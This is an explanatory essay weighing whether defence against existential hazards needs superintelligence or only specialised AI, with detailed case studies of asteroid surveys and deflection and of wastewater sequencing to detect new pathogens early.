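# Does protection from existential hazards require general superintelligence, or is specialised defensive AI enough?

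## What is claimed for AI as a defence, and how to test the claim

An existential hazard is something that could kill all of humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. The usual examples are asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, extreme climate change and engineered pandemics. Many researchers count artificial intelligence (AI) among the worst of these hazards but also hope to use it against the others. Astronomers already run software that searches telescope images for asteroids, and biologists look up protein shapes that an AI system predicted. People disagree about how capable AI must be to give good protection. Some think a collection of specialised systems can provide most of that protection, while others think humanity will need an AI far better than humans at almost everything.

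### The two claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that sufficiently advanced AI "could remove or reduce many other risks to our survival". He imagines an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably does what people want, advising on world-scale decisions, helping to prevent wars and countering new bioweapons. He thinks building it would be dangerous, and compares it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of the disease. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a military version of the argument. In *The free world must prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, he claims that armed forces without superintelligence will be "hopelessly outclassed" within a few years.

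The physicist Anthony Aguirre takes the other side in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), where he argues that governments should halt development short of superhuman general AI and instead pursue what he calls Tool AI, which stays under human control. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he writes that "we may lose surprisingly little" by doing so. He argues that some of the most capable systems are already narrow, and that better nuclear physics does not need an artificial nuclear physicist, because human ones exist and want better tools. If some great benefit turns out to need superintelligence, he adds, people can still build it later, once they know how to do so safely.

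That last reason holds only if nothing terrible happens during the wait, and this is the main point on which Bostrom and Aguirre disagree. Neither has settled the matter for existential hazards. Aguirre writes about the benefits of AI in general, especially in medicine. Bostrom lists protections in a few lines and does not examine which hazards a lesser system could handle.

### Narrow, general and superintelligent

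Narrow, or specialised, AI is a system that its developers train for one task or a small family of tasks. It can produce surprising results within those tasks, as when a chess program finds moves that no human would have predicted, but it does nothing else. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, including some that nobody trained it for, and its range is much harder to know in advance. Aguirre gives the example of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI trained to produce text and that picked up abilities OpenAI had neither predicted nor intended. General superintelligence would be far better than humans at almost every cognitive task and able to act on its own. No such system existed when Aguirre wrote, and none is known as of December 2026.

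Aguirre sees the danger in AI systems that combine three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and the ability to adapt to new tasks) and intelligence, or capability (competence at cognitive work). He uses AGI to mean a system that has all three at or above the level of the best human experts, and suggests reading the letters as "autonomous general intelligence" instead of the usual "artificial general intelligence". Tool AI lacks a high degree of at least one of the three.

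| High autonomy | High generality | High capability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | A program that bids in auctions |
| No | Yes | No | A small language model |
| No | No | Yes | AlphaGo, DeepMind's system for playing Go |
| No | Yes | Yes | An "oracle" that answers hard questions in any field and takes no action |
| Yes | No | Yes | A drone that outflies human champions on a race course |
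| Yes | Yes | No | AutoGPT, a 2023 program that let a language model set its own subtasks |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A human expert; among machines, full AGI or superintelligence |

Keep The Future Human gives the bidding program, the small language model, AlphaGo and the oracle as examples. The drone and AutoGPT fill the two remaining pairs of properties. Aguirre does not call the tools safe. A system with two of the properties has wider uses, and he thinks managing it takes a major effort. He illustrates the difference with a chainsaw and a pet tiger. Both can maim their owner, but only the tiger is dangerous by nature.

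The scheme is weak because it sets no thresholds and a user can add autonomy to a general model afterwards. Aguirre anticipated this problem. In March 2025 he estimated a 90 percent chance that agency, the capacity to pursue goals over many steps, would reach human level through techniques already known, such as wrapping a language model in software that lets it act.

By December 2026 general-purpose agents are in wide use. Someone can hand one a piece of work in the morning and look at the result in the afternoon, and it is not obvious whether to call that a tool. So a straight choice between narrow tools and superintelligence leaves out most of the AI that people actually use. A fair comparison needs three levels:

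- a specialised model, such as one that picks out asteroids in images;
- a general-purpose model under human direction, which includes an agent that works alone for hours on a job that a person chose and will check;
- an autonomous superintelligence.

General-purpose models form a middle level between specialised systems and superintelligence. If one turned out to help a great deal against pandemics, that would count against the view that specialised systems are enough, but it would not be evidence that anyone needs a superintelligence. Toby Ord, the philosopher who surveyed existential risks in *The Precipice* (2020), pointed out in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) that language models are not agents by nature, so governments might be able to outlaw advanced agents and still benefit from advanced systems that are not agents.

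"Under human direction" is a matter of degree, though. Keep The Future Human requires that people make the key decisions themselves, and that any autonomy the system has come with a guarantee, consisting of a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers in other safety-critical fields publish such figures. Training, permissions and monitoring are the main limits on present-day agents, and they give much weaker assurance.

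### What "requires" can mean

Someone who says that protection requires superintelligence may mean that protection is impossible without it. This is the strongest reading and the easiest to check, because a single defence that works against a hazard without superintelligence refutes the claim for that hazard.

They may only mean that protection would come more slowly. Aguirre concedes that cures will take longer with tools alone, and calls this "a real cost". How much a delay matters depends on the hazard. Waiting a decade to prepare for something that happens once in many millions of years adds almost no risk, but the same delay could be fatal if the danger is growing every year.

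Or they may mean that going without superintelligence is riskier than having it. On this reading, tools could do the job in principle, but people using them will fail often enough that superintelligence is the safer choice, even with its own dangers. Bostrom's surgery comparison is an argument of this kind. This reading is the hardest to test because it requires estimating the danger on both sides, and experts disagree most about the danger from superintelligence.

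### Five stages of protection

Intelligence is also more useful for some parts of a defence than for others. Somebody has to notice the hazard, understand it, design a response, and build and deploy it, and at some point enough people have to decide to act together. Failure at any of these five tasks can make the whole defence fail.

Covid-19 was not an existential hazard, but Ord's account of it shows that some stages of defence can go much better than others. Noticing went badly. He thinks metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with known organisms, would have shown China in 2019 that it had a new relative of the SARS virus. Understanding was patchy too, since epidemiologists underestimated how readily the disease spread through the air. Design went remarkably well. Experts had expected a vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several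 quite different ones were ready within one. Factories then had to make billions of doses. Cooperation was strong at first, but within months the response split along national and political lines. An AI that designed the vaccines in a week would not have prevented that split.

### Risks that build up and risks run once

A state risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an asteroid strike. If nobody can deflect asteroids, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. People face a transition risk, or step risk, once, as they move from one situation to another, and moving more slowly does not generally make it worse. The creation of superintelligence is perhaps the clearest case. Andy Fitch, interviewing Ord, concluded that people should deal with state risks as fast as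 possible and manage transition risks at a pace they can sustain.

The forum entry links state risks with nature and transition risks with technology, but some man-made risks are also state risks. The cumulative chance of nuclear war grows with every year that the arsenals exist. The chance of an engineered pandemic accumulates in a similar way once the methods for making one have spread.

Much of the argument for superintelligence is a proposal to accept one transition risk in order to end many state risks. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the transition risk of AI itself. *Superintelligence 27*, a commentary on the book, questions that ranking because astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no trace of another civilisation. If something regularly stops civilisations before they spread,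 carrying on as we are may be more dangerous than it looks. Bostrom's 2026 paper is more favourable to moving quickly, but it takes the standpoint of people now alive, for whom ageing and disease are the main risk that accumulates over time. It does not address which timing would make an existential catastrophe least likely.

Still, humanity cannot wait forever at a constant level of risk. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year leaves only a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years. Ord uses the term "existential security" for a state in which the risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security* explains that reaching this state requires the yearly risk to keep falling or to settle at an extremely low level.

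### How large the hazards are

Ord's book has the best-known estimates. Each is his personal judgement of the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. The podcast hosts of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, discussed them with him when the book came out (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*). In February 2024 he reviewed four of the hazards and said which way each risk had moved. He gave no new numbers because none of the risks had moved enough to change such rounded figures.

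| Hazard | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years (2020) | Direction by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | |
| Naturally arising pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | Mixed (all pandemics together) |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | |
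| Other man-made hazards, such as nanotechnology or a lasting global tyranny | 1 in 50 | |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Mixed (all pandemics together) |
| Unforeseen man-made hazards | 1 in 30 | |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| All together | 1 in 6 | |

Natural hazards pose far less risk than man-made ones. An engineered pandemic is estimated to be more than 30,000 times as likely as an asteroid or comet to end humanity's prospects. Estimates of natural risk are low because *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had posed even a 1 percent risk of extinction in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be about one in 500 million. This argument assumes that natural risk has not been rising, which is doubtful for pandemics in an age of air travel. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that humanity's survival is also better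 evidence about extinction than about a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

There is no such record for the man-made hazards, so the estimates are less certain. Ord warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. The same commentary calls even that too confident, and objects that it is unclear whether "unaligned AI" covers AI that faithfully serves a tyrant. The total of 1 in 6 also includes some defence, because Ord expects people to start taking these dangers seriously. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he would put the total at about 1 in 3 if humanity carried on mostly ignoring them.

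The estimates are rough, but they show which hazards a defence would have to address. Excluding the risk from AI, they add up to about 9 percent, and engineered pandemics and unforeseen hazards account for roughly three quarters of that. Perfect protection against asteroids would hardly change the total.

These estimates also give a first idea of the risk of building a superintelligence for protection. Ord reached his 10 percent for AI by combining a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20 percent chance that, if they do, they lose control of the future. Building a superintelligence for protection makes the first event certain, so the relevant risk is 20 percent, more than twice the 9 percent from all the hazards it is supposed to protect against. Over one century, then, even a superintelligence that eliminated those hazards would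 add more risk than it removed. Over three centuries at the same level of danger, the other hazards add up to about 25 percent, which exceeds the 20 percent risk of building it.

Ord allows for an error of a factor of three, which is enough to reverse either result. The calculation also treats both figures as fixed, but safety research during a wait could lower the 20 percent, and less capable systems could lower the 9 percent.

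## Finding and deflecting asteroids and comets

Asteroids and comets account for very little of the total risk in Ord's table, but no other existential hazard has a more complete defence. Astronomers search the sky every clear night, and in 2022 NASA changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. Most of this work needs no AI, and the AI that astronomers use is specialised and often very small.

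The asteroids and comets of concern are near-Earth objects, whose orbits bring them within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometres across. An asteroid a kilometre or more across could do damage worldwide, and one of 140 metres could devastate a region. The asteroid that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 was about 20 metres across. The existential hazard comes from the largest objects, but surveys look for objects of all these sizes in much the same way.

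### From images to orbits

An asteroid usually looks like a star in a single photograph. Surveys detect it by its motion, so they photograph the same patch of sky several times. ATLAS, a survey that began in Hawaii, takes four 30-second exposures of each patch over about half an hour. Software then subtracts a reference image built from earlier exposures, which removes the fixed stars and leaves whatever has moved or changed in brightness.

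The subtraction also leaves many false detections, such as spikes of light around bright stars and the marks of cosmic rays on the detector. Chyba Rabeendran and Denneau (2021), in *A Two-Stage Deep Learning Detection Classifier for the ATLAS Asteroid Survey*, report around 10 million detections a night. About 98 percent of the apparent moving objects that matched no known asteroid were false. They trained one small neural network to classify each image and a second to judge each set of four images together. The two networks missed 0.4 percent of real asteroids and cut the number of candidates that astronomers had to check by 90 percent.

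This filtering is the main job for machine learning in asteroid surveys. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile photographs the visible southern sky every three or four nights. Its filter is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of numbers across an image to pick out local patterns. The network has three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. It takes three cut-outs, each 51 pixels square, from the new image, the reference image and the difference between them. The layer sizes imply roughly 100,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

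The observatory's engineers kept the network simple so that it could process data as fast as the telescope produces it, using ordinary processors. *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2026) reports an accuracy of 98.06 percent on test data. Acero-Cuellar, Acosta and colleagues, who wrote the paper, warn that the artificial light sources used in training do not represent comets or variable stars, so the accuracy figure does not apply to those.

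The next step is to link detections from different nights. A tracklet, meaning a few detections of one moving object in a single night, gives the object's direction and apparent motion but not its distance. Rubin's software therefore tries 324 combinations of distance from the Sun and speed towards or away from it. For each combination, it works out the resulting orbit and calculates where the object would be on a common date. Under the right combination, tracklets of the same asteroid land close together. The software then fits an orbit to each cluster and discards the poor fits. The whole process uses orbital mechanics and no learned model. In test images from 48 nights, Rubin's astronomers identified 431 asteroids and other solar-system objects, 93 of them new.

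The orbit of a newly discovered object is uncertain, so analysts estimate the chance of an impact by generating many slightly different orbits that all fit the observations. They project each one forward under the gravity of the Sun and planets and calculate the share that hit the Earth.

The estimated chance of an asteroid impact can rise and then fall sharply without anyone having made a mistake, as happened with 2024 YR4. An ATLAS telescope in Chile discovered this asteroid, which is about 60 metres across, in December 2024. By late January 2025 the estimated chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 had passed 1 percent, and the International Asteroid Warning Network issued a formal notice. The estimate peaked at about 3 percent on 18 February and fell almost to zero within a week. New observations narrow the range of places where the asteroid could be on the possible impact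 date. While the Earth remains inside that range, it takes up a growing share of it, so the probability rises. Once the Earth falls outside the range, the probability falls to almost zero.

Settling the matter took more observations, because even a cleverer analyst could not have done it from the January data. Sometimes an old image can take the place of a new observation. *Machine Learning Assisted NEO Discovery and Polarimetric Characterisation with Astronomical Surveys* (Verdoes Kleijn, Grobler and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of one telescope's archive for asteroids on the official risk list. Conventional software recovered only about 40 percent of the appearances that should have been bright enough to detect, so better image analysis might resolve some alarms sooner.

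Holler, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *The Roman Space Telescope as a Planetary Defense Asset*, simulated follow-up observations of asteroids with Roman, a NASA telescope designed for cosmology. In the simulations, a single observation reduced the uncertainty in an asteroid's orbit by 95 to 99 percent for up to a year. However, Roman's standard software would wrongly classify most asteroid streaks as cosmic rays and delete them. Somebody has to write replacement software, and a general-purpose coding agent could plausibly speed that up.

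### Fast asteroids in the Zwicky survey

An asteroid passing close to the Earth can move so fast that it leaves a streak in a single exposure. The Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey telescope in California, searches for these streaks, but more than 99.9 percent of its raw detections are false. Even after automatic filtering, people look through up to a few thousand candidates a night.

Irureta-Goyena, Helou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning to Improve the Discovery of Near-Earth Asteroids*, trained a convolutional network to find the streaks directly. They had only 450 images of real asteroid streaks, so they also made about 20,000 artificial ones. They trained one version on real streaks, one on artificial streaks and one on a mixture, and tested each on 115 images of confirmed asteroids. On average, the networks found 84 percent of the real streaks (completeness), and 82 percent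 of their detections were real (precision). The version trained only on artificial streaks did about as well as the others, so a specialised system need not be limited to real examples.

The team then ran the mixed version on images in which human scanners had marked 317 streaks. It found 80 percent of those and another 697 that a member of the Zwicky team accepted as valid. The 697 are not all new asteroids, since more than 80 percent of the streaks looked like satellites, and at this stage nobody can reliably tell an asteroid's streak from that of a tumbling satellite. The scanners probably never saw many of the extra streaks, because an earlier automatic filter had discarded them. The network missed a fifth of the streaks people had found, so it is better used alongside human scanners than in place of them.

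Performance can drop on different kinds of images. Verdoes Kleijn and colleagues report that the same type of network reached 65 percent completeness and about 44 percent precision on single exposures from another telescope, without image subtraction.

### Choosing which candidates to follow

When a survey finds a possible near-Earth object, a program called digest2 gives it a score out of 100. If the score is at least 65, the Minor Planet Center, the international clearing house for asteroid observations, normally posts the object on a public confirmation page. Other observatories then try to find it again before it is lost. Of roughly 6,000 candidates posted in 2024, about 55 percent proved to be near-Earth objects, and 11 percent were never confirmed.

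Vereš, Cloete and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the discovery of near-Earth objects with machine-learning methods*, trained four kinds of classifier on digest2's detailed scores from 2019 to 2023 and tested them on candidates from 2024. All four were about 93 percent accurate. The team preferred the simplest, a linear classifier, because it missed the fewest real objects. About 95 percent of the candidates it labelled as near-Earth objects were correctly identified. Combined with a few fixed cut-offs, it would have filtered out more than 80 percent of the false candidates. It initially rejected 5.5 percent of the real ones but classified most of them correctly using later observations. None of the new objects it continued to reject was potentially hazardous.

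Rubin will make it harder to sort near-Earth objects from other objects. *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (Singh, Jurić and Ivezić, 2026) cites a simulation in which Rubin alone submits about 129 candidates a night under the present rule, compared with 5 to 27 from all surveys today. Only 8.3 percent of Rubin's candidates would be near-Earth objects. In the paper's own simulated sample, other objects outnumber near-Earth ones by 69 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false candidates.

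Their method, published in November 2026, needs no training. For each tracklet it goes through the possible distances and speeds along the line of sight. Each combination implies an orbit and, given the brightness, a size. A model of the solar system's population then supplies the number of such objects that should exist. Adding these up gives the probability:

P(near-Earth) = N(near-Earth) / [N(near-Earth) + N(other)]

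Each N is the expected number of objects of that kind that could have produced the tracklet. The sum has to give more weight to distant possibilities, because the same patch of sky and range of apparent motion cover more possible positions and velocities at a greater distance. This weight grows with the fourth power of the distance, so doubling the distance multiplies the weight by 16. Digest2 omits this correction and therefore often misclassifies slow, distant objects as near ones.

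In simulation, digest2 selected 269 near-Earth objects along with 287 other objects, while the new method selected 269 along with 11 others. On eleven nights of real Rubin alerts, digest2 picked out 57 of 81 known near-Earth objects and 69 others, while the new method picked out 56 and only 17 others. In a separate set of Rubin data from July 2025, the new method gave high probabilities to four near-Earth objects that nobody reported until 11 to 16 days later. It takes about 12 milliseconds per tracklet on one processor core. It becomes unreliable when the observations span only five minutes, and it cannot recognise a tracklet that mixes observations of two objects.

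### How general-purpose models compare

The closest to a direct comparison comes from a related task, telling real flashes and variable stars from image faults. In *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini written instructions and 15 worked examples for each of three surveys. Its average accuracy was 93 percent. Convolutional networks commonly exceed 98 percent, but they may need hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

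Gemini also explained each decision, and twelve astronomers rated the explanations above 4 out of 5 for coherence on average. When the team had Gemini grade its own explanations, low grades tended to go with wrong decisions. Adding some of these difficult cases to the examples raised its accuracy on one survey from 93.4 to 96.7 percent. This approach would be useful for a new telescope with no archive of labelled images.

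The small networks process an image in milliseconds, while Gemini took several seconds. Rubin's astronomers expect about 10 million alerts a night. At three seconds each, processing them in eight hours would require more than 1,000 copies of the model running in parallel. Stoppa and colleagues estimate that this could cost thousands of dollars a night. A large observatory could afford that if necessary, but the results would be less accurate than those from the small networks. The researchers suggest using the fast network to sort the alerts first and sending only the interesting or doubtful cases to the language model.

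Newer models have not clearly changed this. *AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 set-ups of general-purpose models on 1,500 Zwicky alerts. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, sorted 60.6 percent correctly into five classes, one of which was asteroids. The models scored between 77 and 87 percent on the simpler task of judging whether an alert was real. Human experts scored about 31 percent on a subset of the five-class task, so a single alert may not contain enough information. Anthropic and its competitors have since released stronger models. Speed is also improving. *Generalist Vision-Language Models for Fast Radio Burst detection* (2026) describes sorting radio signals faster than they arrive as a realistic engineering target, but this has not yet been demonstrated. Even a perfect classifier would be limited to what the telescope had recorded.

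### What the surveys miss

In 1998 the US Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects larger than a kilometre within ten years. Astronomers have now found nearly 95 percent, and these discoveries have done more than anything else to reduce the existential risk from impacts. In 2005 Congress extended the goal to 90 percent of objects larger than 140 metres by 2020. NASA missed that deadline, and Holler and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent of these objects are known.

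The Vera Rubin Observatory will find many of the rest, though not always in time. *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (Cheng, Scolnic and colleagues, 2026) simulates 17,424 asteroids hitting the Earth during Rubin's ten-year survey.

| Diameter | Found before impact | Median warning, if found | Found more than a year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 10.5% | 12 days | 0.4% |
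| 20–50 m | 26.8% | 22 days | 2.1% |
| 50–140 m | 50.3% | 106 days | 10.1% |
| Over 140 m | 79.7% | 1,218 days | 39.0% |

The largest size class contains only 59 simulated asteroids, so its percentages are rough. Most of the missed small asteroids were too faint to detect. Rubin photographed most of the larger ones it failed to discover, but not on enough nights close together to link the detections. Better linking software might recover some of these. Finding the others requires another telescope or a schedule that returns to the same patch of sky more often.

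Telescopes on the ground also have a blind spot around the Sun, and the Chelyabinsk asteroid approached from within it. NASA's NEO Surveyor, scheduled for launch in 2027, will observe from space in infrared, which also reveals asteroids that reflect little sunlight. It will search to within about 45 degrees of the Sun, which will shrink the blind spot but not remove it. Astronomers first proposed a version of this telescope to NASA in 2006, so the delay is due more to funding than to a lack of ideas.

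### Deflection and the late-found comet

In September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened that orbit, which had taken nearly 12 hours, by 33 minutes. Debris flying backwards from the crater made the push several times stronger than the spacecraft's momentum alone would have. How much debris flies off depends on the asteroid's material and structure, so the European Space Agency launched a second mission, Hera, to examine the result up close.

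DART changed the asteroid's speed by about 2.7 millimetres a second. A change of that size along an asteroid's path round the Sun shifts its position by roughly 2,500 kilometres over ten years, because the change also alters how long each orbit takes. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so around three such impacts a decade ahead could turn a direct hit by an asteroid of this size into a miss. With a year's warning, it would take about ten times as many. Humanity therefore already has a workable defence, without superintelligence, against a moderate asteroid found early.

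Long-period comets are harder to defend against. They spend most of their time far beyond the planets, where they are too faint to catalogue. They can be several kilometres across. Astronomers discovered comet Siding Spring in January 2013, 21 months before it passed within about 140,000 kilometres of Mars. By comparison, NASA needed about five years to get DART from preliminary design to impact.

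Suppose a comet 10 kilometres across were heading for the Earth and a spacecraft could reach it six months before the collision. Moving it aside by one Earth radius would require changing its speed by about 40 centimetres a second. At a typical comet density of 600 kilograms per cubic metre, the comet would weigh some 300 billion tonnes, so the push required would equal about ten million DART impacts. Heavier spacecraft and faster collisions might reduce that to tens of thousands of impacts, which is still hopeless. The only known method that might work is a nuclear explosion close to the comet, and nobody has tested it.

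A superintelligence could probably design such a mission faster and with fewer mistakes. It might also find the comet in overlooked old images, gaining some months. But the comet would be just as heavy, and deflecting it would still require a rocket and a spacecraft. The best argument for superintelligence here is that, if it controlled a large automated industry, it might build these in months instead of years. But people could save the same time by building the spacecraft in advance. The European Space Agency plans to do something similar for research with its Comet Interceptor, which will wait in space until astronomers find a suitable comet to visit. A spacecraft carrying a nuclear weapon would have to wait on the ground, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids stationing nuclear weapons in space.

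Deeper surveys such as Rubin's should also detect incoming comets earlier, when a smaller push is enough to deflect them. By Ord's estimate, asteroids and comets pose an existential risk of about 1 in 10,000,000 during each decade spent building such telescopes and spacecraft. That risk is far too small to justify rushing to build a superintelligence.

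## Detecting a new pathogen early

Ord estimates that pandemics are a far larger danger than asteroids. A new disease is also harder to search for, because a doctor usually has to name a disease before ordering a laboratory test, while an asteroid survey can detect anything that moves against the stars.

The standard test, the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), copies one chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. It is cheap and sensitive, but whoever designs the test must already know part of the pathogen's sequence. Metagenomic sequencing doesn't require this, because it reads a broad sample of all the genetic material present. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* compares PCR to searching a document for a word and metagenomic sequencing to reading the document.

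This makes metagenomics the clearest example of a hazard-agnostic defence, one that works without anyone knowing in advance which hazard will come. Any list of suspected pathogens will have gaps, because there are many millions of virus species and scientists have not described most of them (Cooke, *Preparing for the unknown*).

### Reading a city's sewage

Sewage carries traces of viruses from people who never see a doctor. Laboratory workers extract the genetic material from a sample, and a machine reads short fragments of it, each from both ends. The two reads from a fragment are called a read pair and total about 300 letters of genetic code.

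The largest public collection of such data comes from CASPER, a network of American laboratories that includes the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) presents data from 1,206 samples, collected between December 2023 and December 2025 at 27 sites that cover 13 million people in nine states. The network generated about a billion read pairs per sample and 1.2 trillion altogether. Its measurements of the Covid virus, influenza A and respiratory syncytial virus followed the trends in PCR tests and clinical data.

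CASPER can also pick up rare infections. SecureBio (2026) describes a measles detection that came from a single case among more than a million people. By March 2026, CASPER had detected measles 21 times. Nobody has yet worked out how many cases it missed, so its detection rate is unknown.

Untargeted sequencing has also found unexpected viruses. *Untargeted longitudinal ultra deep metagenomic sequencing of wastewater provides a comprehensive readout* (2025) describes a year and a half of weekly samples from one site. According to a summary on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, the sequencing detected H5N1 bird flu in spring 2024 and a winter surge of influenza C, which few laboratories test for.

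Britain is building on its polio monitoring. *Sewage detectives* (UK Health Security Agency, 2026) describes a programme that covers about 25 million people in England. The programme tests for a list of known viruses and also uses a less targeted method.

### Finding a threat in the data

The simplest method is to compare each read with a library of known genomes. The software tolerates some mismatches, so a new relative of a known virus, as the Covid virus was in 2019, can show up as a partial match. A virus with no known relative would match nothing, and its reads would be mixed in with many others that nobody can identify.

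A second method searches for signs of genetic engineering. If someone inserts new material into a known virus, the altered genome has junctions where the original sequence meets the insert. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* calls the search for these junctions chimera detection. One program flags sequencing reads that match a known virus up to some point and then stop matching. Another then reconstructs the surrounding sequence so a person can judge what it is.

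The third method tracks growth. *Computational threat detection*, from the Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), as SecureBio's detection team was then called, starts from the fact that a pathogen must multiply in a population before it becomes a threat. Analysts can count each sequence every week and flag any that keeps growing exponentially, say from 5 copies to 10, 20 and 40. This requires almost no assumptions about the pathogen's biology, but harmless microbes multiply too, and chance produces apparent trends. If analysts tested a billion sequences with a method that wrongly flagged one in a million, they would get a thousand false alarms.

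Matching and chimera detection use fixed rules, and growth detection uses ordinary statistics, so none of them needs machine learning. Learned classifiers can recognise some kinds of gene in short reads, but their error rates are still too high for a first pass through a billion reads.

Growth detection is the method that could catch a natural virus unlike anything on file, but it is also the least developed. CASPER's sequencing does not target particular pathogens, but in late 2025 its regular alerts covered only known and engineered ones. The stored data still have some value against a completely new virus, because researchers can search old samples for it once someone identifies it.

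### Testing the search for engineered viruses

SecureBio's team ran chimera detection on 35 billion read pairs from municipal sewage and got 14 alerts. Eight were accidental joins between gut viruses and bacterial RNA. Five came from gaps in the reference databases. The last was a real engineered sequence, a harmless HIV-derived tool that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

A specialist can quickly dismiss the 13 false alarms among the 14 alerts. The number of alerts depends heavily on how many sightings of the same junction the program requires. The team required at least two. With a threshold of one, the program raised about 12,000 alerts, far too many to check by hand. With a threshold of three, it raised four, including the real one. Laboratory methods also affect the number. In 25 billion read pairs from another group, the program raised 64 alerts, many apparently caused by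 a single kind of sequencing error.

The team then tested whether the program could detect viruses known to be present. NAO reports that researchers at the University of Missouri divided a sewage sample into four portions, added a different engineered HIV-derived particle to each of three and added none to the fourth. The program flagged all three particles and nothing in the fourth portion. On average it caught 85 percent of the read pairs that spanned a junction, compared with 71 percent in earlier simulations. In the sample with the smallest share of read pairs from the particle, 329 of 668 million came from it, and the program flagged seven of those.

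This shows that the method works in real sewage. Because the researchers added the particles themselves, the test did not measure how many people would have to be infected to set off an alert.

### How many people catch the virus first

Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, built a statistical model to answer that question. They combined sewage data with estimates of local infection rates to work out what share of reads comes from a virus when 1 percent of people catch it in a week. They counted a virus as detected once 100 of its reads had accumulated. The number of reads needed each week is then roughly:

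reads per week = (100 / share of reads at 1% infected) × (1% / share of people infected at detection)

In data from Northern California, about 1 read in 4 million came from the Covid virus at that infection rate. Detecting a similar virus by the time 1 percent of people have caught it would therefore take about 430 million reads a week. Detecting it at 0.1 percent would take ten times as many, and at 0.01 percent a hundred times as many. The table shows the same calculation for all three American data sets. The costs are the model's estimates for one site.

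| Source of data | Covid virus's share of reads at 1% infected | Reads a week to detect at 1% | Reads a week to detect at 0.01% | Yearly cost, 1% | Yearly cost, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California | 1 in 4 million | 430 million | 43 billion | $144,000 | $2.0 million |
| Southern California | 1 in 16 million | 1.7 billion | 170 billion | $271,000 | $7.9 million |
| Ohio | 1 in 2.6 billion | 260 billion | 26 trillion | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |

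Costs rise more slowly than the number of reads because some expenses are fixed and larger machines are cheaper per read. At a billion reads a week, roughly the number CASPER uses for one sample, the Northern California figures imply detection after 0.4 percent of people have caught the virus, and the Southern California figures imply 1.7 percent. With the Ohio figures, the whole population could catch the virus without it being detected.

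The differences between sites probably come from the sewers and the laboratory methods, so better chemistry could help more than better software. Laboratories can add molecular probes that pull out the genetic material of chosen viruses. In the two Californian data sets, this cut the yearly cost of detecting a Covid-like virus at 0.01 percent by a factor of 24 to 29. But the probes only work for viruses similar to the chosen ones, so using them loses some of the advantage of untargeted sequencing.

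Only about 1 in 10,000 of CASPER's sequences comes from a human virus. Most of the rest come from bacteria, many of which live in the sewers. Sequencing aircraft waste may help avoid this problem. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, describes a comparison of pooled waste from planes at Boston's airport with sewage from the city's treatment plant. The share of sequences from human viruses was typically 13 times larger in the aircraft waste. If 1 person in 1,000 had Covid, detecting it would cost about $1,000 in sequencing with city sewage and $75 with aircraft waste. However, the comparison covered only four days at one airport. Aircraft waste also comes from far fewer people, so it is more likely to miss a rare infection altogether.

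Engineered viruses are harder to detect than the table suggests, since few of their reads include a junction. Chimera detection partly makes up for this by needing only two sightings instead of 100. Its developers estimated that sequencing 25 billion read pairs a week, at about $1.5 million a year, would typically reveal an engineered virus that shed like Covid once 0.2 percent of people in the monitored areas had caught it. With 10 billion read pairs a week, they estimated 0.4 percent.

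Doctors in Wuhan did better than that. They had identified the Covid virus by 8 January 2020, and by one estimate at most 0.06 percent of the city's people had caught it even ten days later. Sewage sequencing is therefore most useful for a virus that spreads widely before it makes people noticeably ill, as HIV did, because doctors would have no unusual patients to investigate.

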